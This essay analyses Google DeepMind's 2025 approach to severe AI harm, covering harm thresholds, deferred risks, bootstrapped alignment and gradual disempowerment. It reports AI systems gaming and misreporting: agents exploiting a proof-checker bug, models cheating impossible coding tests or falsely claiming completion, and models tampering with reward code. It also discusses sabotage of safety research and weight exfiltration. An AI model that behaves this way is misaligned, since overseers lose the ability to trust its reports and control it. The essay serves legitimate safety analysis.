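But a threshold for the size of a harm does not set how likely the harm has to be. California's law covers a "foreseeable and material" risk and gives no probability. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier version of New York's bill required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of contributing to a massacre, few people would call the massacre probable, but many would call the risk material. Changing that wording may have widened New York's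 law more than lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50. Without a stated probability, a company and a regulator who agree on the size of a possible harm can still disagree about whether the law applies.

Developers also can't test directly for a number of deaths. They test what a model can do, and then somebody has to estimate how much damage a person could do with it. Shah and colleagues want researchers to describe the most plausible ways of misusing a model and estimate the expected damage from each. Suppose the researchers estimate that one kind of attack would kill between 100 and 100,000 people. The whole range is above California's threshold, so the attack would meet it despite the uncertainty. OpenAI's threshold falls inside the range, so the attack might or might not meet it. Without any threshold, the researchers would have nothing to compare the estimate with.

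### Arbitrary edges

Any numerical threshold separates some cases that are nearly the same. An attack that kills 51 people is hardly worse than one that kills 50, but only the larger one passes California's threshold for casualties. The legislative history also suggests that nobody derived this number from a theory of catastrophe. The threshold was more than 100 people in an earlier California Assembly analysis of the bill and more than 50 in a later analysis. The $1 billion threshold for damage stayed the same, so the damage the bill treated as equivalent to one casualty doubled from $10 million to $20 million.

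Small differences in wording also change which harms qualify. If an attack killed 10 people and seriously injured 45, all 55 would count toward the threshold in California's SB 53, but only the 10 deaths would count toward the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which mentions only "fatalities". OpenAI gives that figure as one example of a systemic risk, so the attack could still qualify in another way. SB 53 also requires the harm to come from a "single incident", so, like the 2025 approach, it is hard to apply when copies of one model do many small harms at once.

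A fixed sum of money also becomes a lower bar over time. With inflation of 3 per cent a year, $1 billion loses half its value in about 24 years. Inflation does not affect the threshold of 50 deaths. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers, but the review does not cover the harm figures.

An arbitrary numerical threshold is tolerable in a law whose main duties are to publish and report. If the threshold is slightly too low, some companies will have to report on risks that are not quite catastrophic. The same error would do more harm if passing the threshold forced a developer to stop work. Lawmakers can also make any single cutoff matter less by using several thresholds, as California does. There, a developer that loses control of a frontier model must report the incident if it causes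 even one death or bodily injury.

### Harms that are hard to count

Damage to democratic institutions may kill nobody and destroy no property. Suppose a government used AI to manipulate an election and then abolished elections. This would not reach California's figures or those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework unless the takeover also led to violence or economic collapse. Shevlane and colleagues would count it if it disempowered the public widely enough. Shah and colleagues' phrase "significantly harm humanity" could also include it, which is an advantage of a definition without numbers.

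OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how a numerical definition can affect what a company tracks. Until April 2025, its framework included a category for dangerously persuasive models. OpenAI then removed the category, saying that such risks did not fit the framework's definition of severe harms. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns them to other measures, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning. Zvi Mowshowitz was unconvinced by this reasoning. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he pointed out that the old framework's top level for persuasion described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. It is easy to imagine such a model doing enormous damage, but much harder to show how it would cause thousands of deaths.

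European rules brought the subject back. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation, including election interference, but describes its approach as exploratory and sets no capability levels for it, as it does for the other three kinds of risk. OpenAI thinks that monitoring a model in use will often work better for this risk than testing it before release. Listing a harm without a number therefore keeps it within the framework, but doesn't set a definite point at which the company must act.

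Some researchers convert everything into money. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems, with estimated costs from $30 billion to $550 trillion. It scores their severity on a logarithmic scale:

severity = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The costliest scenario scores 100 and the least costly 71, although the first does about 18,000 times as much damage. The study also uses the cost estimate to represent how long the harm would last, because the scenarios rarely contain enough detail to estimate duration separately. It uses economic impact because that was the most tractable measure, and acknowledges that it may not be the perfect one. On this measure, a dictatorship that kept the economy growing would score very low.

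Another solution is to put countable and uncountable harms on the same scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses five levels of severity. The fourth, "severe", includes up to a million deaths, financial losses of $100 million to $10 billion, and the breakdown of democratic institutions. This avoids putting a price on democracy, but somebody still had to judge which harms belong at the same level. For privacy, that level starts at a leak affecting more than a million people, which few would consider as serious as the breakdown of democratic institutions.

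## Which AI capabilities does the approach cover, and which does it defer?

Shah and colleagues choose which risks to address now by how foreseeable the capability behind each one is. They propose research and safeguards when they can see how current methods might produce the capability, and defer the risk to later research when it would take an advance that is not yet in sight. They need this criterion as well as a definition of severe harm because nearly any danger could become severe if some AI system were capable enough, and no research team can work on all of them.

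### The rule for deferring a risk

The rule is a response to the evidence dilemma, which is that precautions against severe harm have to start before anyone has much evidence to guide them. Safeguards are much easier to design once researchers know how a capability will arise. In 2015, for example, some of the most impressive AI programs learned to play games by maximising a score. Chatbot safeguards designed from that evidence would probably have focused on scores and missed jailbreaks, which exist because users can talk to the system.

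Later evidence may show that a deferred worry was unfounded, or it may suggest a better safeguard. But waiting is safe only if that evidence comes before the danger. Shah and colleagues therefore assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually.

This assumption limits how much capability a given increase in inputs can add, but not how quickly inputs can grow. Suppose each tenfold increase in inputs makes AI one step more capable. If that increase takes a year, safety researchers have a year to study each step. If AI systems speed up the work so much that the increase takes a month, the researchers have a month. The assumption holds in both cases, so the rule also requires safety research to speed up along with AI.

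In *On Google's Safety Plan* (April 2025), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the continuity assumption "scary as all hell". He saw fairly abrupt jumps between OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and expected larger ones once AI systems contributed more to AI research. He thought it reasonable to plan mostly for gradual progress, but he wanted a company to decide in advance who could stop work after a sudden jump and what would happen next.

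Mowshowitz also warned that gradual gains in capability can have abrupt effects. If a cyberattack has ten steps and all of them must succeed, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete the attack 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, the success rate rises to 60 per cent, and at 99 per cent it reaches 90 per cent. A developer would get much more warning from testing the individual steps than from waiting for successful attacks. Deferral therefore works only if somebody is running tests that give early warning. Shah and his co-authors do not name a test result that would end a deferral when they state their rule.

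Shah told Robert Wiblin, in an interview recorded in December 2025, that he expected people to see problems coming. He thought safety methods might not transfer once AI systems become powerful enough to take over, but said researchers could already work on the underlying difficulties, such as overseeing superhuman systems. This argument supports the work in the plan more than it supports the deferrals, because the plan proposes no specific work on the risks it defers.

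### What the approach covers

The approach covers chatbots, reasoning models and agents. On several other subjects, Shah and colleagues cover one part and defer another.

| Subject | Covered | Deferred |
|---|---|---|
| New concepts | Concepts that a system learns in training, even if people do not easily understand them | Novel concepts that a system forms through strong learning while in use |
| Unintended goals | A wrong goal that shows itself in an unfamiliar situation | Goals that change as the system learns after training |
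| AI that improves AI | Research of the kind people do | Systems that edit their own weights |
| Abilities beyond the human level | Moderately superhuman abilities | The novel risks of superintelligence |

The approach can cover very different systems because it relies on general methods, such as oversight and monitoring, instead of a separate defence against each danger. Shah and colleagues regard a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, as a somewhat more capable chatbot with similar risks. Such a model could also help with monitoring, as a slow, compute-heavy check between a lightweight automatic filter and a human auditor.

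Agents bring new risks because they can act. A misaligned system could more easily copy its weights out of the laboratory if it had network-scanning tools, so developers have to control an agent's tools much more carefully than a chatbot's. Shah and colleagues add that a system with a robot body might develop weapons and use them as threats. This example goes beyond Exceptional AGI, which requires only non-physical tasks.

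The misuse plan should also work for dangerous capabilities that do not exist yet, if developers identify them in time. But it assumes that these capabilities will appear in leading models from a few central developers. If a capability came from combining many simple components, an attacker could rebuild any component that had safeguards, so blocking access to one model would achieve little. The attack programs that Britain's cyber-defence agency described in autumn 2026 come fairly close to this because they combine cheap open models with other software, though they still depend on models that were expensive to train.

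Superhuman concepts are the most ambitious part of the scope. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to judge a move by the Go program AlphaGo. They rely on amplified oversight, in which AI systems assist the human judge. They acknowledge serious theoretical problems in the worst case, but think the overseer has enough advantages to handle a system with "moderately stronger" capabilities, though they do not say how much stronger that is.

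Mowshowitz agreed that such oversight would work up to some level of AI capability, but doubted that this level was very high. He proposed testing it by asking people who cannot program to judge programming work with the help of AI. The experimenters could have programmers check the verdicts, then try larger or smaller gaps in skill. Failure would be a clear warning, but success would not prove that experts could oversee a superhuman system, whose work nobody could check in this way.

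### Why goal drift is deferred

A language model can learn from its input without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model shown three words in an invented code may work out the code and translate a fourth. Shah and colleagues worry about a far stronger version, in which a system reasons for so long and so well that it forms new concepts and changes how it represents the world.

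This could change the system's goals, because goals depend on concepts. Suppose developers train a system to respect people's consent, and it later arrives at a theory of the mind in which nothing quite corresponds to consent. It would then have to reinterpret its old goal, and might do so in a way that horrifies its developers. Philosophers and AI researchers call this an ontological crisis. Tests before release could miss the danger because the new goal would not exist yet.

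The approach covers goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but makes it behave wrongly in new situations. One example is the coding system whose learned goal was to get its changes into use, not to write good code. Developers may catch this fault before release by training and testing the system in more varied situations.

Shah and colleagues gave several reasons in 2025 for thinking that goal drift was not close:

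- Reasoning models were improving, but their reasoning seemed much too weak to cause an ontological crisis.
- The researcher Ajeya Cotra had argued in 2020 that AI would probably lag well behind people at meta-learning, or learning how to learn, for a long time. In-context learning is one form of it.
- ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that its makers designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, tests the same skill.
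- Today's networks process a whole text in parallel during training. This makes training fast, but it limits how many reasoning steps they can perform one after another, so very powerful reasoning might require a new design.

They expected many of their methods to extend to goal drift, and said that researchers should keep monitoring how well AI systems learn.

### A conflict with the definition of Exceptional AGI

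Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new skills "essential to generality". But Shah and colleagues list "strong in-context learning that can produce novel concepts" among the things their approach does not address. They mention it under superintelligence, although they call it "a capability that humans possess".

A system could fully meet the definition of Exceptional AGI and still exceed what the plan covers. For example, a physicist who gets a result that no theory explains may spend months developing a new concept that does. The top 1 per cent of physicists are presumably very good at this. A system that matched them in physics, and matched equally strong people in most other fields, would be an Exceptional AGI, and it would probably also have the kind of learning that the plan sets aside.

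A wide range of skilled work includes research, where new concepts matter, although people learn many skills, such as using a spreadsheet, with ideas they already have. A developer could retrain the system whenever it needed a new skill, and the plan does include training after release. The new concepts would then come from gradient descent, where the plan's oversight applies. But a system that had to go back to its developer for each new skill would be a poor learner by the standards of a skilled adult.

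Morris and colleagues do not say that a system must pass the learning tasks, so some Exceptional AGIs could be weak learners. The plan would cover these systems, but it would not be enough for Exceptional AGIs that learn well.

Shah and colleagues are best read as offering the "Exceptional AGI" level only as an illustration. On this reading, the list of cases and the focus on gradient descent set the boundary, and they do not contradict themselves. But then "Exceptional AGI" is a misleading name for the scope, because the plan covers systems that perform at about that level mainly because of what they learned in training.

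### Does the evidence of 2026 still support deferral?

AGI Society reported that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was beating the median person on nearly all levels of ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles. This undermines the argument, based on such puzzles, that AI lags behind people at learning. Astra also did far better when the surrounding software let it build on its earlier reasoning.

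Learning the rules of a small puzzle is a much smaller change than rethinking how the world works. In Google DeepMind's June 2026 report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues find that current models are clearly weak at continual learning (building up skills from experience over time), planning, and tasks with very long inputs. They also find that giving a model more computing power to think with helps at first, but its performance soon levels off. These limits support the 2025 judgement that an ontological crisis was not imminent.

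Alexander Lerchner, a member of their team, suggests that models face a deeper limit. Because they learn mainly from what people have written, they may be able to recombine human concepts but not discover basic new ones from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model would reach general relativity if it were trained on an equally large body of text containing only pre-Newtonian science. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a similar test in 2025 and said that AI would clearly fail it. AI systems have since solved famous mathematical problems, which shows great skill within an existing framework but does not settle whether they could create a new one for physics.

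But deferral depends on whether a capability is foreseeable, and continual learning now is. According to Genewein and colleagues, researchers broadly agree that today's methods are not enough for human-level AGI and are "frantically working" to add what is missing, such as better working memory, nearly unlimited context and continual learning. Genewein and colleagues expect an AGI-level system to be able to keep learning from its interactions. If they are right and systems this powerful arrive by 2030, which is plausible under the 2025 approach, systems that keep learning after their release will arrive within the period the plan is meant to prepare for.

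Memory can matter without changing a model's weights. Genewein and colleagues point out that a system becomes more capable, and its behaviour can change, when it can use notes, papers or software that it or another system produced earlier. They describe an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

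The agents did not go through an ontological crisis, and their cheating is probably closer to the misalignment that the plan already covers. But many changed their behaviour because of what they learned from other agents, without being retrained. Tests of a single model before release could easily miss this. In April 2025, Mowshowitz already suspected that goal drift was closer than the paper assumed. The evidence does not show that he was right about the extreme version, but it justifies starting specific work on systems whose behaviour changes as they learn.

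### AI systems that do AI research

Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems will help build better AI systems, which will help build still better ones. They expect this to happen mainly through the kinds of research people already do, such as writing code and running experiments. Their plan covers the resulting risk that a misaligned system could secretly sabotage safety research. Such a system would be an agent doing harm in the course of its work, so the plan's oversight and monitoring apply to it as they do to other agents.

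Google DeepMind defers the risks of a system that edits its own weights because the company does not expect this in the foreseeable future. The boundary is unclear because an AI system doing research could write an ordinary training program and run it on a copy of itself. People do this kind of research too, but here it would change the system's own weights. The approach probably covers this case, since the change comes from gradient descent and people can inspect the program and the training data. The deferred case seems to be a system that alters its weights directly.

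By 2026, the first part of this forecast looked sound. Genewein and colleagues say the automation of AI research has only just begun, but weak cycles of improvement are arguably already under way. AI helps people write research code, plan experiments and design chips, and a model's best answers can become training data for its successor. In one case, AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks.

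The number of artificial researchers could also grow very quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people would take years. They estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of software, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow 18-fold in about 15 months. The new researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, so research would not necessarily go 18 times faster.

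Such growth could produce new dangers before anyone has prepared for them. Shah and colleagues also want to use AI to speed up safety research. They expect safety and capabilities research to accelerate at roughly similar rates at first, because they share tasks such as running experiments and preparing data, but they find it hard to predict whether this will last. If AI begins to help capabilities research much more, they say, developers may have to invest more in applying it to safety. They defer the question of how to do so.

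In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute give a reason to expect a gap. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones without clear standards of success, such as deciding what an experiment implies. Researchers who want a more capable model can usually measure whether they have succeeded. But alignment researchers cannot safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to cause a disaster, so they have to judge its safety from indirect evidence.

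Suppose AI makes the crisp tasks ten times faster and people still do the fuzzy ones at the old speed. If fuzzy tasks took up 10 per cent of the time in capabilities research, that research would become 5.3 times faster. If they took up 50 per cent of the time in safety research, it would become only 1.8 times faster. These percentages are invented, but if fuzzy tasks took up any larger share of safety research than of capabilities research, the condition that safety research keeps pace would fail. A developer could let AI do the fuzzy tasks as well, but then people would have to trust judgements they find hard to check.

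### Stopping short of superintelligence

Shah and colleagues use "superintelligence" as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does, to mean general intelligence developed to an almost unimaginable degree. They defer its novel risks because such a system would probably have abilities that nobody has thought of, and researchers cannot design safeguards against those.

Mowshowitz said that Google was "punting" on superintelligence, goal drift and recursive self-improvement, though he praised it for saying openly what it had put off. He was not quite right about self-improvement, which the approach partly covers. His stronger objection was that work on a foreseeable risk can still start too late. Developers' decisions now may also determine which safeguards are possible later. For example, a company that wants to read its systems' reasoning may have to choose a suitable design long before those systems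 become dangerous. If it waits for better evidence, it may already have built its systems around a design whose reasoning nobody can follow.

*From AGI to ASI* deals with the systems that the 2025 plan leaves for later. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI. They also discuss what could slow progress, including a shortage of good training data, rising costs and deliberate regulation. They do not know which obstacles will matter most, but they cannot rule out that progress will keep accelerating.

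The 2025 approach does not easily account for superintelligence that arises from groups of agents. Genewein and colleagues think that millions of fast copies of a human-level system could together amount to a superintelligence, even if no single copy was a genius. If effective compute grew tenfold a year and a developer used all the growth to run more copies, 1,000 copies could become a million in three years. No individual system would have gained a new ability, so a developer who tested only single models for superintelligence would see no change. Shah and colleagues recognise that systems become harder to oversee when developers run them on a large scale, but they treat superintelligence mainly as a matter of new capabilities.

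Genewein and colleagues examine how the technology might advance, and they do not supply a safety plan for any of these routes. Where they discuss safety, they mostly describe ideas and open problems. For example, theorists have worked out how an AI system could be indifferent to being switched off, but nobody has turned this into a practical guarantee for the most advanced models. AI systems that only answer questions might be safer than agents, though even they could have an incentive to manipulate the people who ask.

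The report also identifies an "evaluation problem". Developers need a way to judge systems that outperform people, but AI systems under strong pressure to score well tend to find flaws in automatic tests. Genewein and colleagues suggest using AI to create new tests and watch for cheating. The agents that objected at the simulated conference are an encouraging sign, and the experimenters thought they could have contained the cheating if able to punish it or call for help. But such monitors would have to resist persuasion and collusion. Keeping systems aligned as they move beyond human ability also remains an open problem, so the 2026 report describes the deferred systems more clearly but does not show how to make them safe.

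### Can aligned systems align their successors?

The 2025 approach offers a general answer to superintelligence, which it calls bootstrapping. Shah and colleagues expect that automated researchers may have made human ones obsolete before a superintelligence exists. If people can align one generation of AI, that generation can help align the next, and do it better than people could. The plan therefore only has to produce systems good enough to continue the work, instead of aligning a superintelligence directly.

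Shah and colleagues say that only the plan's first defence, training an aligned model, makes bootstrapping possible. The second defence, which restricts and monitors a model in case that training has failed, might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster. But it cannot make the model try its best at safety research, and people might not notice if the model sabotaged research that was too new or difficult for them to verify.

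Bowkis and colleagues argue that bootstrapping could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. In the version they examine, each generation of agents helps produce an overall safety assessment of the next. If the assessment looks good enough, the developer uses the new agents to help assess their successors. An honest mistake in one assessment could let a dangerous system through.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to find than those researchers make. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Eventually the arguments for a system's safety may become too difficult for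 any person to follow.

Models already misreport difficult work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and in 29 per cent of cases OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. Bowkis and colleagues say people can catch many such errors fairly easily today, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to check.

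Even correct results can lead to a wrong conclusion. If three tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a misaligned model and their errors are independent, all three will miss it only once in a thousand cases. If they fail together because they rely on the same false assumption, the chance is still 10 per cent. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate between AI systems, one of the main methods in the 2025 plan, has no good solution to this problem.

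The risk also accumulates over generations. If each handover has a 95 per cent chance of success and a failure is permanent, the chance that ten handovers all succeed is only about 60 per cent. The chances would be better if each generation was more reliable than the last, as Shah and colleagues hope, or if a later generation could detect and correct an earlier mistake. They would be worse if the difficulty of the work increased faster than the systems improved.

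Mowshowitz recalled that people who worried about AI used to consider alignment research the last task they would want to give an AI system, because it requires such good judgement and trustworthy values. He still thought handing it over would be extremely difficult, but saw no practical alternative. Bowkis and colleagues do not reject the idea either. They want researchers to find ways to train agents to do well at tasks that people cannot reliably judge, either by training them on easier tasks and predicting how the skill will carry over, or by breaking the hard tasks into parts that people can check. Neither method is ready, and without one, people could not tell a successful handover from a failed one, because both would come with a convincing safety assessment.

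## Which harms does the approach leave out, and why?

Google DeepMind's 2025 approach leaves out some harms because they are too small, some because severe cases seem unlikely, and some because a developer's technical tools cannot solve them. Some of the excluded harms could be as bad as anything the plan covers. These exclusions are separate from the decision to defer certain capabilities, such as goal drift.

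### Grave harms below the bar

The severity limit excludes most of the harm AI does today. A biased loan decision, a phone fraud or bad medical advice can ruin someone's life without significantly harming humanity. Shah and colleagues note that most publicly known misuse of generative AI manipulates information, for example through deepfakes that improve a political candidate's image or scam calls that impersonate someone. Most of these cases would not be severe enough to fall within the approach's scope.

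The lawsuits against Character.AI, a company whose users create and talk to customised chatbots, show how grave a harm below the bar can be. *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (CBS News, 2026) reports that several families sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its platform. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that it had also struggled to earn revenue. The bankruptcy does not establish that the chatbots caused the deaths.

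Even if every claim is true, these deaths are not severe harm in the plan's sense, because each is a separate incident that killed one person. But small incidents can add up. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and raises each user's yearly risk of suicide by 1 in 100,000. It would cause about 1,000 deaths a year, and investigators might not notice, because the deaths would be scattered across many countries and each would have other possible causes. Samuel Albanie, who co-wrote the plan, told Filan that the approach does not explicitly handle a related kind of harm, which builds up piecemeal across many actors, perhaps using different companies' models.

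Google DeepMind does test for some of these smaller harms. Shah told Wiblin that before every launch the company checks whether a model will help write suicide notes or incite violence, and will not release it if the results are bad enough. He thinks the AI safety community generally puts too much emphasis on testing before release, but he makes an exception for these tests because a model's tendency to misbehave can change a lot from one version to the next.

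### Small examples of misalignment

Two of the plan's examples of misalignment, a system that marks down loan applicants from minority groups and an assistant that flatters its users, also fall short of severe harm. Shah and colleagues include them because they define their risk areas for AI harms in general before limiting the plan to severe ones. They expect severe harm mainly from systems that pursue long-term goals, and consider faults like bias and flattery easier to spot and fix.

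Small faults can still be evidence about large ones. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers trained models in settings that rewarded minor cheating, such as flattery. The models went on to tamper with their own code to change how they were rewarded, though only rarely and in an artificial setting. The experiment therefore does not show that flattery leads to disaster, but it gives a developer who cares only about severe harm a reason to study flattery.

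### Why the plan leaves out mistakes

In the plan, a mistake is harm that an AI system causes unknowingly. One of its examples is a system that took a sarcastic remark seriously and suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to do more damage as AI agents act in the world. These mistakes often happen because an agent lacks information that a person would have. Doctors and nurses pass on a lot of important information by talking, so a system that sees only the digital records could make a bad decision about a patient. Splitting a large task among several agents can lead to similar mistakes. An agent working on one part may not know what the whole is for, and the agent that assembles the parts may not know their weaknesses. Shah and colleagues compare this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, after managers failed to take concerns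 from lower levels seriously enough.

Google DeepMind nevertheless thinks an AI's mistake alone is unlikely to cause severe harm. Where an attack is possible, defenders already build systems to withstand sabotage, and those defences should also stop accidents. Elsewhere, it expects the safety engineering that has worked for human mistakes to work for AI mistakes too.

The comparison with sabotage holds only if the defences apply to the system that makes the mistake. A hospital's protection against hackers would not stop its own AI system, which has legitimate access, from prescribing the wrong dose. The human safety record may also be a poor guide to AI, because a hundred copies of one model could misread the same warning at the same time, which a hundred human grid operators are unlikely to do. Engineers can reduce this danger by having a different kind of system check the model's decisions,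 so the danger is a reason to adapt safety engineering to AI rather than abandon it.

The authors accept that severe harm from mistakes is more plausible in two settings:

- **Scientific research.** An AI system might invent something catastrophic without realising the danger. Their example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Biologists warned in 2024 that immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria. Without that warning, an AI system could have developed them unaware of the risk.
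- **Military use.** The stakes are extreme, and competition could push armed forces to use AI despite the risks.

They offer four remedies for mistakes. Developers can make systems more capable, since these mistakes come from a lack of ability or information. People can keep AI out of situations where a few wrong actions could be catastrophic, as the leaders of the United States and China did when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Engineers can add a "shield", which checks that each action is safe before the system carries it out. An AI system that cooled data centres used one to stay within safe operating limits. Developers can also test a system in stages, as they do with self-driving cars.

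All of this suits a power grid, where engineers know how much load a line can carry and can program a shield to block anything higher, but it suits scientific research much less well. Nobody can write a shield against a danger nobody has thought of, or keep AI out of dangerous research that looks harmless. Testing in stages does not help if the first organism to escape can reproduce. A more capable system might foresee the danger, but it would also make more discoveries. According to the paper's discussion of limitations, the plan would be stronger if it covered new technologies that favour attackers, which AI scientists might develop.

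The obvious way to reduce the risk from military AI is to keep AI out of the most dangerous decisions, but the competition that creates the risk also makes this hard to do. A government that leaves those decisions to humans may fear defeat by a rival with faster, automated forces. It would probably need an agreement with that rival, which no AI developer can provide.

Mowshowitz largely accepted the exclusion of mistakes. Without an intelligent adversary, he argued, people can use their own intelligence and the AI's to fix the problem. But he noted that the definition covers only the AI system's mistakes. For example, an official might order a harmful policy because of a miscalculation, and a system might carry it out as asked. This is not misuse, because the official meant no harm, and the system did what its user intended. Mowshowitz suggested widening the area to include human mistakes.

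### Structural risks

Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems. They do so because each risk may need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that one developer cannot create. People may also disagree politically about what would count as a solution.

| Scale | Examples of structural risks |
|---|---|
| Individual | AI companions and entertainment draw people away from real relationships and pursuits; people lose their sense of achievement as AI does their work; nobody knows which information to trust |
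| Society | People gradually lose control as AI takes over political and economic roles; misinformation and inequality weaken democracy; surveillance entrenches dictatorships; reliance on one AI assistant for moral decisions fixes a society's values; AI systems may be conscious, which would raise the question of how to treat them |
| World | AI makes it easier to attack while denying responsibility, which upsets the balance between attack and defence |

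These examples range from losing some satisfaction at work, which would not significantly harm humanity, to a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which would on almost any view. The authors write that the problems on their list "may or may not count as severe harm". They leave out the whole list either way, so severity cannot be the reason.

AI consciousness fits this group poorly. If a company created systems that could suffer, it might be able to prevent the harm by changing its own training methods, without any new institution. The harm would also fall on the AI systems, whereas severe harm in the plan means harm to humanity, so AI suffering on any scale would not count unless people were harmed too. Albanie mentioned AI suffering to Filan as an example of a risk outside the paper's scope.

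### The argument that gradual disempowerment could be existential

Gradual loss of control is the clearest example of a potentially severe harm that the approach excludes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that it could permanently disempower humanity and even lead to extinction, without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or any attempt by AI systems to seize power. Shah and colleagues cite this paper when they exclude the risk.

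The argument starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests reasonably well. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more: these systems cannot function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour.

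AI could remove this dependence if it did most work better and more cheaply than people. A company that kept people closely involved in its decisions would lose business to one that did not, and a country that relied on human officials and soldiers could fall behind its rivals. Each decision to replace people might make sense for whoever made it. The dependence could disappear even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough.

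They compare the political effects with those in states that live on oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in the same position. If it also automated its police and army, it would no longer have to worry that officers and soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd.

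At first, people could grow richer while losing influence. Suppose an economy of 100 units grows fivefold while labour's share falls from 60 per cent to 15 per cent. Total pay rises from 60 units to 75, but the rest of the economy grows from 40 units to 425. Most people might welcome the extra income without noticing how little their spending now influenced what companies produced. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would later outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many could not afford basic necessities.

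The state could tax AI and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make citizens dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. People could also live on shares in AI companies. Against this, Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's counterargument that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with great wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. These replies show that an income does not by itself guarantee political power, but not that redistribution must fail.

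Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch's estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. This is one person's judgement, and the argument in their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, is also mainly theoretical. They call for better ways to measure how much influence people still have, and ask whether there are tipping points beyond which people could not regain it.

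### Replies to the argument

One disagreement is about whether people could lose power in this way if AI systems were well aligned. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, treats the argument mainly as an account of how competition contributes to two more familiar dangers, misaligned AI and the concentration of power among a few people. If that is right, Google DeepMind's work on misalignment would address a good part of the problem. Aligned AI advisers could warn people that they were losing influence, and shareholders and governments would still control the systems they owned.

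But a warning doesn't help people who can't act on it. A minister, for example, might understand what was happening and still be unable to stop while rival countries carried on. If a few shareholders and officials kept control, everyone else would have lost it. The same notes accept one of the paper's main points about culture, which is that a culture has until now had to keep its people productive, and therefore alive, to last. That constraint would disappear if AI did the work.

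*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios in which people gradually lose power assume that AI progress will continue without interruption. This is a weakness if mass unemployment or political unrest would cut off the investment that AI development needs. The loss of power might then stall while people still had enough influence to reverse it. But it might continue if governments saw AI as the way to restore order or keep up with their rivals.

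*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets out how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without controlling AI directly, much as an airline passenger chooses where to go without flying the plane. But the passenger has that choice only while the airline needs customers, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose this kind of influence.

The way people use chatbots may already show part of this process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such teams could outcompete those workers by being faster, even if their work fitted human values less well. Important work would then gradually move away from what people want, even while people still did some of it.

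These replies mostly concern how likely gradual disempowerment is and how it would happen. If it ended in extinction or permanent powerlessness, the harm would clearly be severe.

### Is it enough to leave the problem to governance?

Shah and colleagues agree that the problem is serious, but say it needs a "bespoke approach" and leave it to future work. They say governance is at least as important as technical safety. They also expect some of their research to help. For example, if developers learn to train models to follow imprecise goals, regulators could set rules that nobody can write as exact instructions, such as a ban on manipulating voters.

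This division of labour is reasonable for tax policy or arms control, which no AI company should decide. Mowshowitz defended Google on similar grounds, writing that it could identify some problems but not solve them.

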